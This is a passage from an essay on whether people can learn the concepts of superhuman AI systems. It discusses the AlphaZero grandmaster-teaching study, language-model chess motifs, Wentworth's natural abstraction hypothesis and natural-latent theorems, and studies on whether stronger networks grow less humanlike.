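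The post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, on the chess site Lichess, makes the more basic objection that strong players often know and spot the relevant idea but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. For example, provoking a pawn weakness with a bishop is an old trick, and the hard part of the g5 puzzle is seeing the queen sacrifice at the end of the line. If this is usually what happens, AlphaZero is ahead because it calculates better. In one published puzzle that fits this explanation well, a grandmaster feared an attack on the king, which AlphaZero could allow because it had found a tactical answer.

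However, calculation can't easily explain the improvement, because an hour of looking at solutions doesn't make a grandmaster calculate faster. It might show them which lines are worth calculating, and chess concepts are useful largely because they do this. So the objection is strong against the claim that the players had lacked these concepts before, but weaker against the claim that they learned something.

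### How far the result reaches

The study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The 13 concepts came from the small minority that had passed a teachability test, and the method could find only concepts that correspond to a single sparse direction, so it would have missed anything the network encodes in a more complicated way. The team also rejected puzzles in which AlphaZero's judgement was unstable. AlphaZero might therefore have concepts that no person could learn and that were never shown to a grandmaster.

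However, the teachability filter did not guarantee that people could learn a concept. A student network, unlike a person, shares its teacher's structure and much of its training. The grandmasters also got only four worked examples per concept, with no explanation and no chance to ask what would happen after a different move. Schut and colleagues suspect that more time and an interactive version would have helped.

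This counts against the fourth premise of the argument about readable code, that people cannot acquire a machine's concepts with an acceptable amount of effort. After an hour's study, the grandmasters seem to have been able to learn at least a few ideas that a machine discovered by itself. But they were among the top 0.004 percent of ranked players and had decades of practice. An organisation that needed people this skilled to review every new design would soon not have enough reviewers.

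The journal version makes more cautious claims than the preprint. The preprint's abstract describes AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp", while the journal version calls the study a proof of concept and states that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

No larger study of this kind seems to have appeared by late 2026. Outsiders cannot repeat the work exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the team withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. They could instead use Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. A good replication would teach some players a concept while others spent the same amount of time on unrelated AlphaZero solutions. It would judge the players' moves by their strength as well as by how often they match the engine's. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of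 Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues analyzed only ordinary chess positions, so a replication could also include other kinds.

### Teaching in words and in code

Later work has mostly looked at better ways to teach. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that an AI system teach a superhuman chess concept through conversation. The system would give examples, quiz the learner to find gaps in their understanding, and then test whether they could recognise the concept in new positions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a similar standard for scientific discoveries, calling a machine learner *ultra-strong* if it can explain its findings well enough for people to use them. The strongest test would be whether scientists could then solve problems or make predictions that they couldn't before.

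Newer models can explain their moves in English, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes, but an explanation can sound convincing and be wrong. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) found a way to check. They took 100 positions from master games and used a recent version of Stockfish to generate positions that might follow from the best move and from a weaker one. They then gave a language model four positions of each kind and had it write a "motif", a short Python function that returns True for positions following the best move and False for those following the weaker one.

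They tested each motif on 24 new positions in three groups of eight. The first group followed from the good move and the second from the weaker move. The third also followed from the good move, but included a later mistake that lost the advantage. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

When Press and Golubev asked models for motifs directly, the models did badly. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent, and one of its motifs only checked whether the white queen was on d1 and the black queen on a5, which happened to fit the examples. The researchers then had each model propose motifs one at a time and kept those that occurred more often in winning positions than in losing ones, across a collection of 200,000 positions. Choosing from these motifs raised Fable's average to 29.6 percent, the best of the eight models they tried. This is still worse than tossing a coin for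 each position, which would average about 35 percent on this measure because a coin does not favour one answer, whereas many motifs give the same answer nearly every time.

Most of the motifs use ordinary chess ideas, such as having more pieces or keeping both bishops. A few are stranger, such as one from the model GLM-5.2 that counts only the pieces on the sixteen central squares and requires a lead of two points there. The function is explicit but doesn't show why those squares should matter so much. Press and Golubev also note that their score measures how well a motif separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it matches the engine's own reasoning.

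Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods. They preferred the ones based on the tested motifs in 60 percent of 232 choices, but the margin of error included an even split. On questions where all the players who answered agreed, the figure was 75 percent. Nobody tested whether reading the explanations helped the players choose a move in a new position.

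## The natural abstraction hypothesis and when concepts can be translated

AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet its network learned to track king safety and to assign the pieces values similar to those in beginners' books. These concepts may come from the structure of chess, in which case any strong enough player would learn them. If the same is true outside chess, a superhuman designer would share many concepts with people, which would make the first premise of the argument against readable code much weaker.

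John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), turned this idea into a hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis has three parts, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer variables than the system itself contains everything about it that matters far away.
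- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries.

### Why the world might supply the concepts

A gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. Wentworth's main explanation for why such short summaries exist is chaos. When balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows with each collision, until nobody can predict where any ball will be. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box never change, so an observer can still rely on those. The same quantities describe a gas, where the balls are molecules. Any mind that wants to predict the gas has to track those quantities, because little else about it can be predicted.

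Wentworth thinks science keeps finding that controlling a small number of variables is enough to get consistent results. Someone studying sleds for the first time might suspect that a sled's speed depends on the slope, the weather or the phase of the moon. In practice, controlling about a dozen variables makes the speed consistent.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) add an argument from language in *Natural Latents*. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, although countless ways of sorting the world would fit those examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word.

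These arguments are good for gases and gears but weaker for something like justice, which probably depends on human instincts and history as well as on the outside world. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader describes navigators in traditional Polynesia, who steered between two islands by picturing a third, sometimes imaginary, and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, though an imaginary island couldn't serve as one. The navigators found Western maps just as baffling. They had the same kind of brain as the anthropologists and sailed a real ocean, but used different concepts to cross it.

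Wentworth claims that natural concepts are roughly discrete, with clear gaps between them, so two people who both have a concept of snow almost certainly have the same one. He doesn't claim that every mind has every natural concept. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but would form one if they moved somewhere cold.

Another reader pointed out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that people today might be a "pre-0 culture" with respect to some concept that a superintelligence will invent. Such a concept would be both natural and superhuman, so the first premise could hold even if the hypothesis were entirely true. The hypothesis would mainly make the fourth premise less likely, because people could probably learn a missing natural concept as islanders learn about snow.

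### How far Yudkowsky disagrees

Yudkowsky expects a machine's thoughts to translate badly into human ones. Wentworth believes that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is right. If so, Wentworth thinks, a faithful translation of a human concept into the machine's terms might exist but be extremely long, and people who study the insides of AI systems would find only rough correlations that fail to hold in new situations.

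In a reply under the post, Yudkowsky took a milder position than the one Wentworth attributed to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects less overlap with human concepts in the system's concepts about what it can do with things, and much less in concepts that depend on its own workings.

His example is "easy to understand". Ease is not a property of the environment, and a mind without anything like effort might have no such concept. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky puts human values in this group too. He also guesses that they disagree more about whether anyone could reliably make a trained AI system pursue a chosen goal, even with a good translation. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to achieve that either.

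The two of them therefore largely agree about electrons. But a designer also needs concepts about what it can build and which methods will work, and Yudkowsky expects those to diverge more. One commenter suggested that people can translate even these concepts by treating them as facts about the mind that has them. "Hard for this system" might become "takes this system more than a thousand steps of search", which a person could measure without finding the task hard themselves. Some of these translations might be very long.

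### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and David Lorell later replaced "roughly the same concepts" with a precise question. Two observers, Alice and Bob, each have a model that gives probabilities for two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model also has a *latent variable*, a quantity that the model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Alice's is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

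Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions.

- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- *Mediation*: in each model, the latent explains all the dependence between the two parts. For someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* means that a person could work out the latent from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

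Temperature is their standard example. Suppose a gas has settled in a sealed container, and X₁ and X₂ are the exact molecular states of two well-separated chunks of it. Each chunk alone contains enough molecules to determine the temperature almost exactly, so temperature is redundant. Temperature also mediates between the chunks. If one is hot, the other is too, but someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing more about the second chunk from the speeds of the molecules in the first.

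### The theorem

The central result is that a mediating latent determines every redundant latent. The proof for two chunks of gas is short enough to give in words.

If Bob's latent mediates between the chunks, it must determine the temperature. Suppose instead that 20 and 30 degrees were equally likely given one of its values. Either chunk alone gives the temperature, so given that value, each chunk would be in a 20-degree state half the time and a 30-degree state the other half. Mediation makes the chunks independent given Bob's latent, so a quarter of the time the first would be at 20 degrees while the second was at 30. This is impossible, because the two chunks always have the same temperature. The same argument works for any two temperatures that both have some chance.

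So if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, whatever his latent is. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use the complete state of the first chunk as his latent, because someone who knows that state exactly can learn nothing more about it from the second chunk. Alice's latent must then be a function of that state. Bob could also use the second chunk's complete state, so Alice's latent must be a function of that too, which is what redundancy requires.

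If Alice's latent included both the temperature and the speed of one molecule in the first chunk, it would still mediate between the chunks, but nobody could recover that speed from a model that contained only the temperature. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each latent determines the other, just as a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times and notes which side came up more often. A second thousand flips will nearly always give the same answer. Seeing them leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first answer, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first answer to within about 0.12 bits.

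Many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. The heights of two brothers are correlated, for example, but no fact that a person could read exactly from either height alone would explain the whole correlation.

### Recovering concepts in each direction

Suppose people have a natural concept, such as the temperature of a gas, and a machine has its own model of that gas. If the people and the machine make the same predictions about the chunks, and the machine's latent mediates between them, then that latent determines the temperature. The machine may have no variable called "temperature", but someone who knew its latent could in principle calculate the temperature.

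This direction still works if the machine is the better predictor, including when it uses connections that people have missed. The proof requires only that the temperature is the same in both chunks and that the machine's latent explains all the dependence between them.

The condition is stricter in the reverse direction. If the machine has a natural concept, people's model is certain to contain it only if their latent also explains all the dependence. A machine may predict better than people because its model captures some dependence that theirs misses. Their latent then fails to mediate, and the theorem guarantees nothing about what their model contains.

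A reader of *Natural Latents* suggested that if a superintelligence isn't much better than people at modelling some part of the world, there should be at least an approximate translation for that part. The reply was yes, provided that the theorem still holds when there are small disagreements about the observables. It doesn't always, but a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program, does.

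Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists can use natural latents to choose concepts that later theories will preserve, as general relativity preserves Newton's gravity as an approximation. In that example, someone with the better model can recover the old concept, but this relationship wouldn't have helped anyone in Newton's time extract curved spacetime from Newton's equations.

### A concept that one line can teach

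A small example shows that the failure of the guarantee can look worse than it is. Let X₁ be a pair of random bits, and let X₂ be another pair, chosen at random from those with the same *parity* as X₁. A pair's parity is whether it contains an even or odd number of 1s. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| X₁ | X₂ = 00 | X₂ = 11 | X₂ = 01 | X₂ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
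| 11 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Parity is a natural latent here. It is redundant because either pair determines it. It also mediates because, given even parity, X₂ is equally likely to be 00 or 11 whatever X₁ is.

Suppose a person looks for connections by comparing one bit of X₁ with one bit of X₂. They find nothing, because all four combinations of those two bits are equally common. Comparing three bits at a time wouldn't help either, because any three of the four bits are independent. The person will conclude that the pairs are unrelated and give all sixteen combinations of the four bits a probability of 1/16, so their model contains no parity. The theorem doesn't apply to them, because a machine that knew about parity would assign different probabilities to the observables.

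But it takes only one line of code to teach them:

```
parity = (a + b) % 2
```

Once they know that this number is always the same for both pairs, they can predict the last bit from the other three. Their predictions now match the machine's, and any latent that explains those predictions must determine parity. So if the theorem doesn't cover a concept, that is no evidence that people can't learn it, because the theorem covers what someone's existing model contains, and learning changes that model.

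### When the concept is longer

The lesson was short because the reader already knew about addition and remainders. The example was also small enough that a learner who had never thought of parity could have found the pattern by listing which pairs occur together. With a hundred bits on each side, X₁ would have about 10³⁰ possible values, and the learner would almost certainly never see the same value twice. A learner who thought of testing for parities could still find the rule from a few hundred examples with ordinary algebra, but one who didn't would see only noise in any realistic amount of data.

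*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* illustrates how natural latents can appear as neat blocks in a grid of probabilities, as in the table above, but only if the rows and columns are in a helpful order. Shuffling them removes the visible pattern without making the latent any less natural, so a concept can be natural and still very hard to notice.

The fact shared by X₁ and X₂ could be a natural latent even if it took a hundred thousand lines of code to compute, because the definition doesn't limit how hard a latent can be to compute. A reader with the code could run it on each part, confirm that the answers match and use them to make predictions, but they wouldn't know what the answers meant.

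Wentworth's replies to comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggest a partial way around this. He notes that the typical DNA sequence of a kind of tree is a summary too large for a human brain, yet people can refer to it, estimate it and reason about what it would predict. Similarly, a reader might know that a long function computes whatever two modules have in common, and predict what would happen if someone cut the connection, without knowing why the function works.

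Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed Wentworth's theory in 2023, consider this neglect of computation one of its main gaps. They point to functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two enormous primes is one example. The product determines the primes, so in the theorem's terms a model that contains the product also contains the primes, but no published method can recover them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A machine's variables might likewise determine a human concept that is practically impossible to compute from them. Wentworth agreed with the criticism and said that the representation of concepts had become his main line of work.

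### Which parts of the world to compare

The three reviewers also objected that the answer depends on how someone divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are either both near position +1 or both near −1. The side they are on is a natural latent, since it can be read from either particle. If a physicist instead describes the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

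Wentworth replied that space provides a strongly preferred way to divide things up, because physical effects pass between neighbouring places. He sees no reason to use variables that mix several distant regions. The reviewers were not fully convinced, since physicists routinely use one such variable, the centre of mass. His reply is reasonable for gases, but it would help less with a computer program, whose variables needn't correspond to places.

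Another complaint was that the early theorems described what remains of a signal at an infinite distance, while the useful concepts are the ones that survive for a limited distance. For example, a gear's rotation matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this complaint too, and the 2025 theorem needs no infinite limit.

The most serious criticism was about evidence. Wentworth had presented the hypothesis as something to test, but the reviewers found no major experiment almost two years after he announced the project. The theorems also didn't support some of his central claims, such as that the summaries contain few variables. Wentworth conceded that he had got overexcited about that claim. He had run some small experiments on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and said he was trying to find the right theory before he worried about defending it. The later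 theorem doesn't provide the missing evidence either. It applies if natural latents exist and both sides have models of the right kind, but whether the world contains many natural latents is still an empirical question.

### Whether agreement comes from the world or from the minds

Harwood thinks that minds share concepts because the minds are alike. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, he describes a game played on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. The player can flip the colour of any square, and scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white one in the bottom half. A program could play perfectly with 36 separate rules, one for each square. If its makers penalised long programs, it would probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" instead. If the game instead rewarded white squares around the edge and black ones in the middle, the program would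 need "edge" and "middle".

So even in the same world, a system's concepts depend on its limits and goals. Harwood worries that once the hypothesis has an exception for every difference in limits or goals, it will amount to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

Wentworth replies that the hypothesis does make a risky prediction: systems with different goals and limits should still converge on the same concepts if they are highly capable across many tasks. He would consider the hypothesis refuted if they didn't. A system could avoid natural concepts by simulating every particle, which would be correct but require far too much computation, or by using bad concepts, which would need little computation but give wrong answers. He expects any reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient to use natural concepts. Another commenter suggested putting both of Harwood's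 players on the same board, where each would have to predict the other and would need the other's concepts to do so.

This seems a good answer for general-purpose systems, and Harwood's game is too narrow to refute it. But a general-purpose designer can write narrow programs. It might share most of its concepts about the physical world with people and still fill a successor with modules as specialised as the grid player. Which concepts are efficient also depends on the hardware. A machine with vastly more memory than a person could use finer distinctions than any person would find worthwhile.

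Harwood later worked on the theory himself. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, he and Jeremy Gillen describe finding a fatal flaw in another of Wentworth and Lorell's proofs after about twenty hours of study. The proof was supposed to show that wherever a looser kind of natural latent exists, one that can contain some randomness, a strict one exists too, with errors at most nine times as large.

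In 2026 Lorell spent about a month getting AI models to write a new proof in Lean. Their proof allowed errors to grow by a factor of 1,771, so a total error of 0.01 bits could become nearly 18 bits. Contributors soon used AI to reduce the factor to 96, and tests suggest that the true value is about 2. Lorell considered the original argument too ugly to write out in prose. The main theorem doesn't depend on it, but part of the theory of translating machines' concepts now has an AI-written proof that people don't yet fully understand.

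### Concepts about algorithms

Temperature and snow are features of the physical world, where people and machines can observe the same things. But much of what a designer knows is about algorithms, where it is often unclear what X₁ and X₂ should be.

The greatest-common-divisor program from earlier turns 48 and 18 into 6 and 0. If X₁ is the pair of numbers at the start and X₂ is the pair at the end, then the divisor, 6, is a natural latent. Anyone can work it out from either pair, and someone who knows it also knows the final pair, so the starting pair gives them no more information about the final one.

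If X₂ is instead the pair after the first step, the divisor is still redundant, because the program preserves it, but it no longer mediates. Someone who knows only that the divisor is 6 can't tell that the second pair is 18 and 12, while someone who knows the first pair can. So the same concept in the same program is natural for one choice of observables and not for another, and the theory doesn't determine which choice is right.

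The reason the program works is even harder to treat as a latent variable, because latent variables are quantities that could have had other values. The temperature, for example, could have been 30 degrees instead of 20. But a number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide the remainder when 48 is divided by 18. Probability theory gives a proven mathematical fact a probability of 1, so learning it provides no information in the technical sense, however much it helps a person. Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample consists almost entirely of such facts.

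For code, agreement on observables can also be too easy. Anyone who has the divisor program can predict its output perfectly by running it. They can use the starting pair as their latent, which satisfies the mediation condition, and the theorem correctly implies that this pair determines the divisor. They could satisfy every condition of the theorem without ever thinking of a common divisor.

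## Whether concepts move away from human ones as systems get stronger

The theorems about natural latents can't show how many of a strong machine's concepts will resemble human ones. Researchers have tried to measure the resemblance by comparing networks of different strengths with one another, with people and with monkeys. If Olah's curve is right, concepts should get clearer as networks approach human level and stranger after they pass it. Several studies have found that stronger networks are less like people, but the change usually starts well below human level, so superhuman concepts are unlikely to have started it.

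### Networks that grow alike

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn different tasks from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text should come to represent the world in similar ways.

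The usual test runs 1,024 pictures through a vision network and their captions through a language model. For each picture, researchers list the ten others with the most similar activations, do the same for its caption, and count the items that appear on both lists. Two unrelated networks would share about 1 percent of the listed items by chance. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models increased as the models got better.

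*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of that growth came from the way people measure similarity. Larger networks have more activations, and with only about a thousand items to compare, some measures give wide networks a high score even if they have nothing in common. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, so the best pair will probably score well by chance.

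Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, then repeating the whole search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they knew how high a score chance alone could produce. They then rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (observed score − chance threshold) / (1 − chance threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. If chance can produce 0.5, an observed score of 0.6 shrinks to 0.2.

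Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, a standard measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for the overlap between lists of neighbours stayed near 0.85. Better networks agreed more about which things are alike, but not about how far apart they are.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they joined all the items into one tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models had in common. Stronger models shared more links, including those that hold the whole collection together. But the trend flattened when they counted only shared links that had nearly the same length in both models.

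*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more general worry that larger networks offer more opportunities for meaningless correlations. Shuffling is a reasonable defence, because a meaningless match should survive the shuffle and raise the threshold. So the convergence seems real, though narrower than Huh and colleagues suggested. It is also little evidence about superhuman systems, because the language models Gröger and colleagues tested came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are weak by current standards.

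### Convergence that depends on the learner

The LessWrong post *Convergent abstraction hypothesis*, from May 2026, accepts that different systems often arrive at the same concepts, and compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to move quickly through water and both have backbones. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they look nothing like sharks. Similarly, two learners might share a concept because they have similar data, goals and structure, and might stop sharing it if one of these changes.

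The post's main example is image recognition. An ordinary classifier and a person will agree about nearly every photograph of an apple, but a barely visible change to the photograph can make the classifier label it a toaster with high confidence. The classifier's concept of an apple therefore matches the human one on natural pictures but differs from it on altered ones.

A team led by Fort trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once and required the same answer for all of them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For instance, when a picture of a cloud was altered to be classified as a mountain, it gained a dark outline and the white of the cloud became snow. The training pictures still came from the internet, so the more human concept of a mountain depended on the classifier's structure.

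The distinction between convergent learning and a structured world matters for predicting what an AI-designed system will be like. One commenter objected that the two are inseparable, since wings evolve repeatedly only because the laws of physics make flight possible. That is true of wings, but human-like concepts should survive a radical redesign if they come mainly from the world, whereas they might be lost if they depend on today's data and architectures and the designer changes both.

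### Vision networks and people

Networks can also resemble each other without resembling people. Two image classifiers might both learn to identify a product by the watermark on its stock photographs, which would increase their measured similarity.

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with people. They used online games in which players highlighted the parts of a picture that would help someone else recognise the object. The main game had produced maps of these parts for nearly 200,000 images. The team made similar maps for each network by calculating which pixels most affected its answer. They scored the match between human and machine maps as a percentage of the match between maps from two groups of people.

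Players usually chose an animal's face or the working part of a tool, such as the blade of a shovel. DenseNet121 matched their choices best, but scored only 38 percent. ConvNext was the most accurate network, naming 85.8 percent of objects correctly, but its match score was 22 percent, the same as that of a network with 63 percent accuracy. Only half of the 84 networks matched players' choices better than a single average map, which mostly marked the centre of the picture. The team found a similar trade-off in a test where 199 people had less than a second to recognise animals in partly hidden pictures.

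The trade-off was avoidable. When Fel and colleagues trained four networks to match the human maps as well as to name objects, the networks became more like people and more accurate than the same designs trained only to name objects. At least at this level, familiar features could do everything the unfamiliar ones did. This counts against the second premise of the argument about readable code, that the concepts people lack are essential.

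In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) measured how well networks' activations predicted the firing of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps primates recognise objects. The predictions improved as networks got better at ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, until accuracy reached about 70 percent, where networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' firing. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted the firing less well.

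The team found the same reversal in a second set of recordings with hundreds of networks. About as accurate as people were 111 of them, and only four, all from one family, were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small network from 2019, but four related networks are too few to show what happens above human level. The decline starts too early to be the one at the right-hand end of Olah's curve, because a network with 70 percent accuracy is still clearly worse than a person at the task.

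Other researchers have found the opposite trend. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 594 vision networks with recordings of brain activity and found that more accurate networks matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.53. Both results could be correct if similarity rises across the whole range of networks but falls among the most accurate. The studies also used different recordings and measures, and results in this field depend heavily on the choice of measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) lists studies in which similarity to people or their brains rose with accuracy and then levelled off, hardly changed with network size, or fell as networks became more complex.

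We have good reason to distrust small differences in these scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that very different vision networks receive nearly equal scores for similarity to the human visual cortex. On one standard measure, the best networks matched a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did, so that measure can't distinguish between them.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether comparing models by how well they predict human choices can identify the right model when the answer is known. They fitted twenty vision models to 4.5 million human choices of the odd one out among three objects. They then used one model to generate artificial choices and refitted all twenty to those choices. Even with millions of artificial choices, the model that had generated them matched best less than 80 percent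 of the time.

### Machines that make different mistakes

Researchers can also compare models with people by their answers alone. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested whether 45 models failed on the same pictures as people did. The pictures were 80 filled-in silhouettes that ten people had tried to identify in an earlier experiment.

The score adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Suppose a model and a person each get 80 percent of the pictures right and make independent mistakes. They will both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of the pictures. If they agree on 84 percent instead, the score is 0.5, because 84 is halfway between 68 and 100.

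Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the observers. Only four of those matched people's mistakes as well as people matched one another's, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The other thirty typically reached about 78 percent of the human level of agreement. The four exceptions show that a model can be more accurate than people and still make humanlike mistakes. This is one of the few studies with many models above human level, though only at naming silhouettes.

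### How memory makes a reader less human

Language models show a similar decline, and here the cause is fairly clear. People read unexpected words more slowly. A language model gives each next word a probability, from which researchers can calculate the word's *surprisal*, which is higher for less probable words. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of three bits. If a model predicts text as people do, the surprisal of each word should track how long people take to read it.

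*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested thirteen models from two families. The larger ones were better at predicting words but worse at predicting how long people took to read them. Names were an important source of error, because people took longer to read them than the larger models' surprisal implied. Oh and Schuler think this is because large models memorise so much of their training text.

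A person who stumbles over a minor politician's name and a model trained on a thousand mentions of it both have the concept of a politician, but the model has memorized more. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the models that best predict reading times behave like simple counts of short word sequences. Few people would say that such models understand language in a more human way than other models do.

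The decline can begin very early in training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a comparison of models with brain activity at 34 stages of training, over 300 billion tokens (pieces of text). The match was best after 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or got worse. It followed the models' grasp of grammar more closely than their ability to use language for reasoning or practical tasks. Models have barely begun training at that stage, so passing human level again cannot explain the change.

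### Human chess concepts in the deeper layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov and colleagues looked for human concepts in different layers of one chess network. The 18-layer network plays at roughly grandmaster strength without search. For each of six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where pawns protect a knight deep in enemy territory), they trained probes to distinguish positions that illustrate the concept from positions that don't.

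In layers 2 and 5, the best type of probe was right about 80 to 85 percent of the time for well-defined concepts, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. By layer 15, its accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent. Two other types of probe were less accurate, and their accuracy also fell in deeper layers.

Lomasov and colleagues compared layers of a single chess network and concluded that the network becomes less human as it becomes more capable. They didn't compare weaker networks with stronger ones, and a deeper layer isn't a better chess player than an earlier one, because the network needs all its layers to choose a move. Their result therefore doesn't give a point on Olah's curve. The network also isn't far above human level.

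The falling accuracy could have three quite different causes.

- *The network no longer needs the concept.* A driver who has used a map to decide to turn left can put the map away. Similarly, the last layers might contain little except which move to play.
- *The network stores the concept in another form.* A simple probe adds up weighted activations. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two activations is on. Whatever the weights, the sums for the two cases with one activation on add up to the same total as the sums for "both off" and "both on". The sums can't be higher in both cases where the concept is present than in both where it is absent, so the probe will make mistakes even though the layer contains the concept perfectly.
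- *The network has replaced the concept with a foreign one.* This would support the first premise, that a strong designer will use concepts people lack.

The probes can't distinguish these causes. To show that new concepts have replaced the human ones, someone would have to identify what the deeper layers contain, change it, and check that the moves change as predicted. Schut and colleagues attempted something like this when they extracted new concepts from AlphaZero. Even then, the human concepts in the early layers might influence the move, since the later layers get all their information about the board from the earlier ones.

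Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on *Chess960*, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. The probes became less accurate, which the team took as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. They put the drop at 10 to 20 percent, but their detailed results show drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. Some of the drop may also come from the probes themselves, which were trained only on ordinary chess positions.

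### Readable neurons in large models

The most optimistic recent evidence comes from the same line of research as Olah's curve. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, revisits InceptionV1, an image network Cammarata had studied with Olah. Many of its neurons had seemed to mix unrelated concepts. A famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers thought networks packed several concepts into each neuron because they had more concepts than neurons.

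Cammarata now thinks this was mostly a mistake. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

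Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them readable at every size. A small one might have a single neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds. The small networks' concepts were cruder but not more confused, which is a problem for Olah's idea that weaker models are confused because they lack the capacity for clean concepts.

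Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls these estimates preliminary and warns that they depend on what counts as one job. Results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

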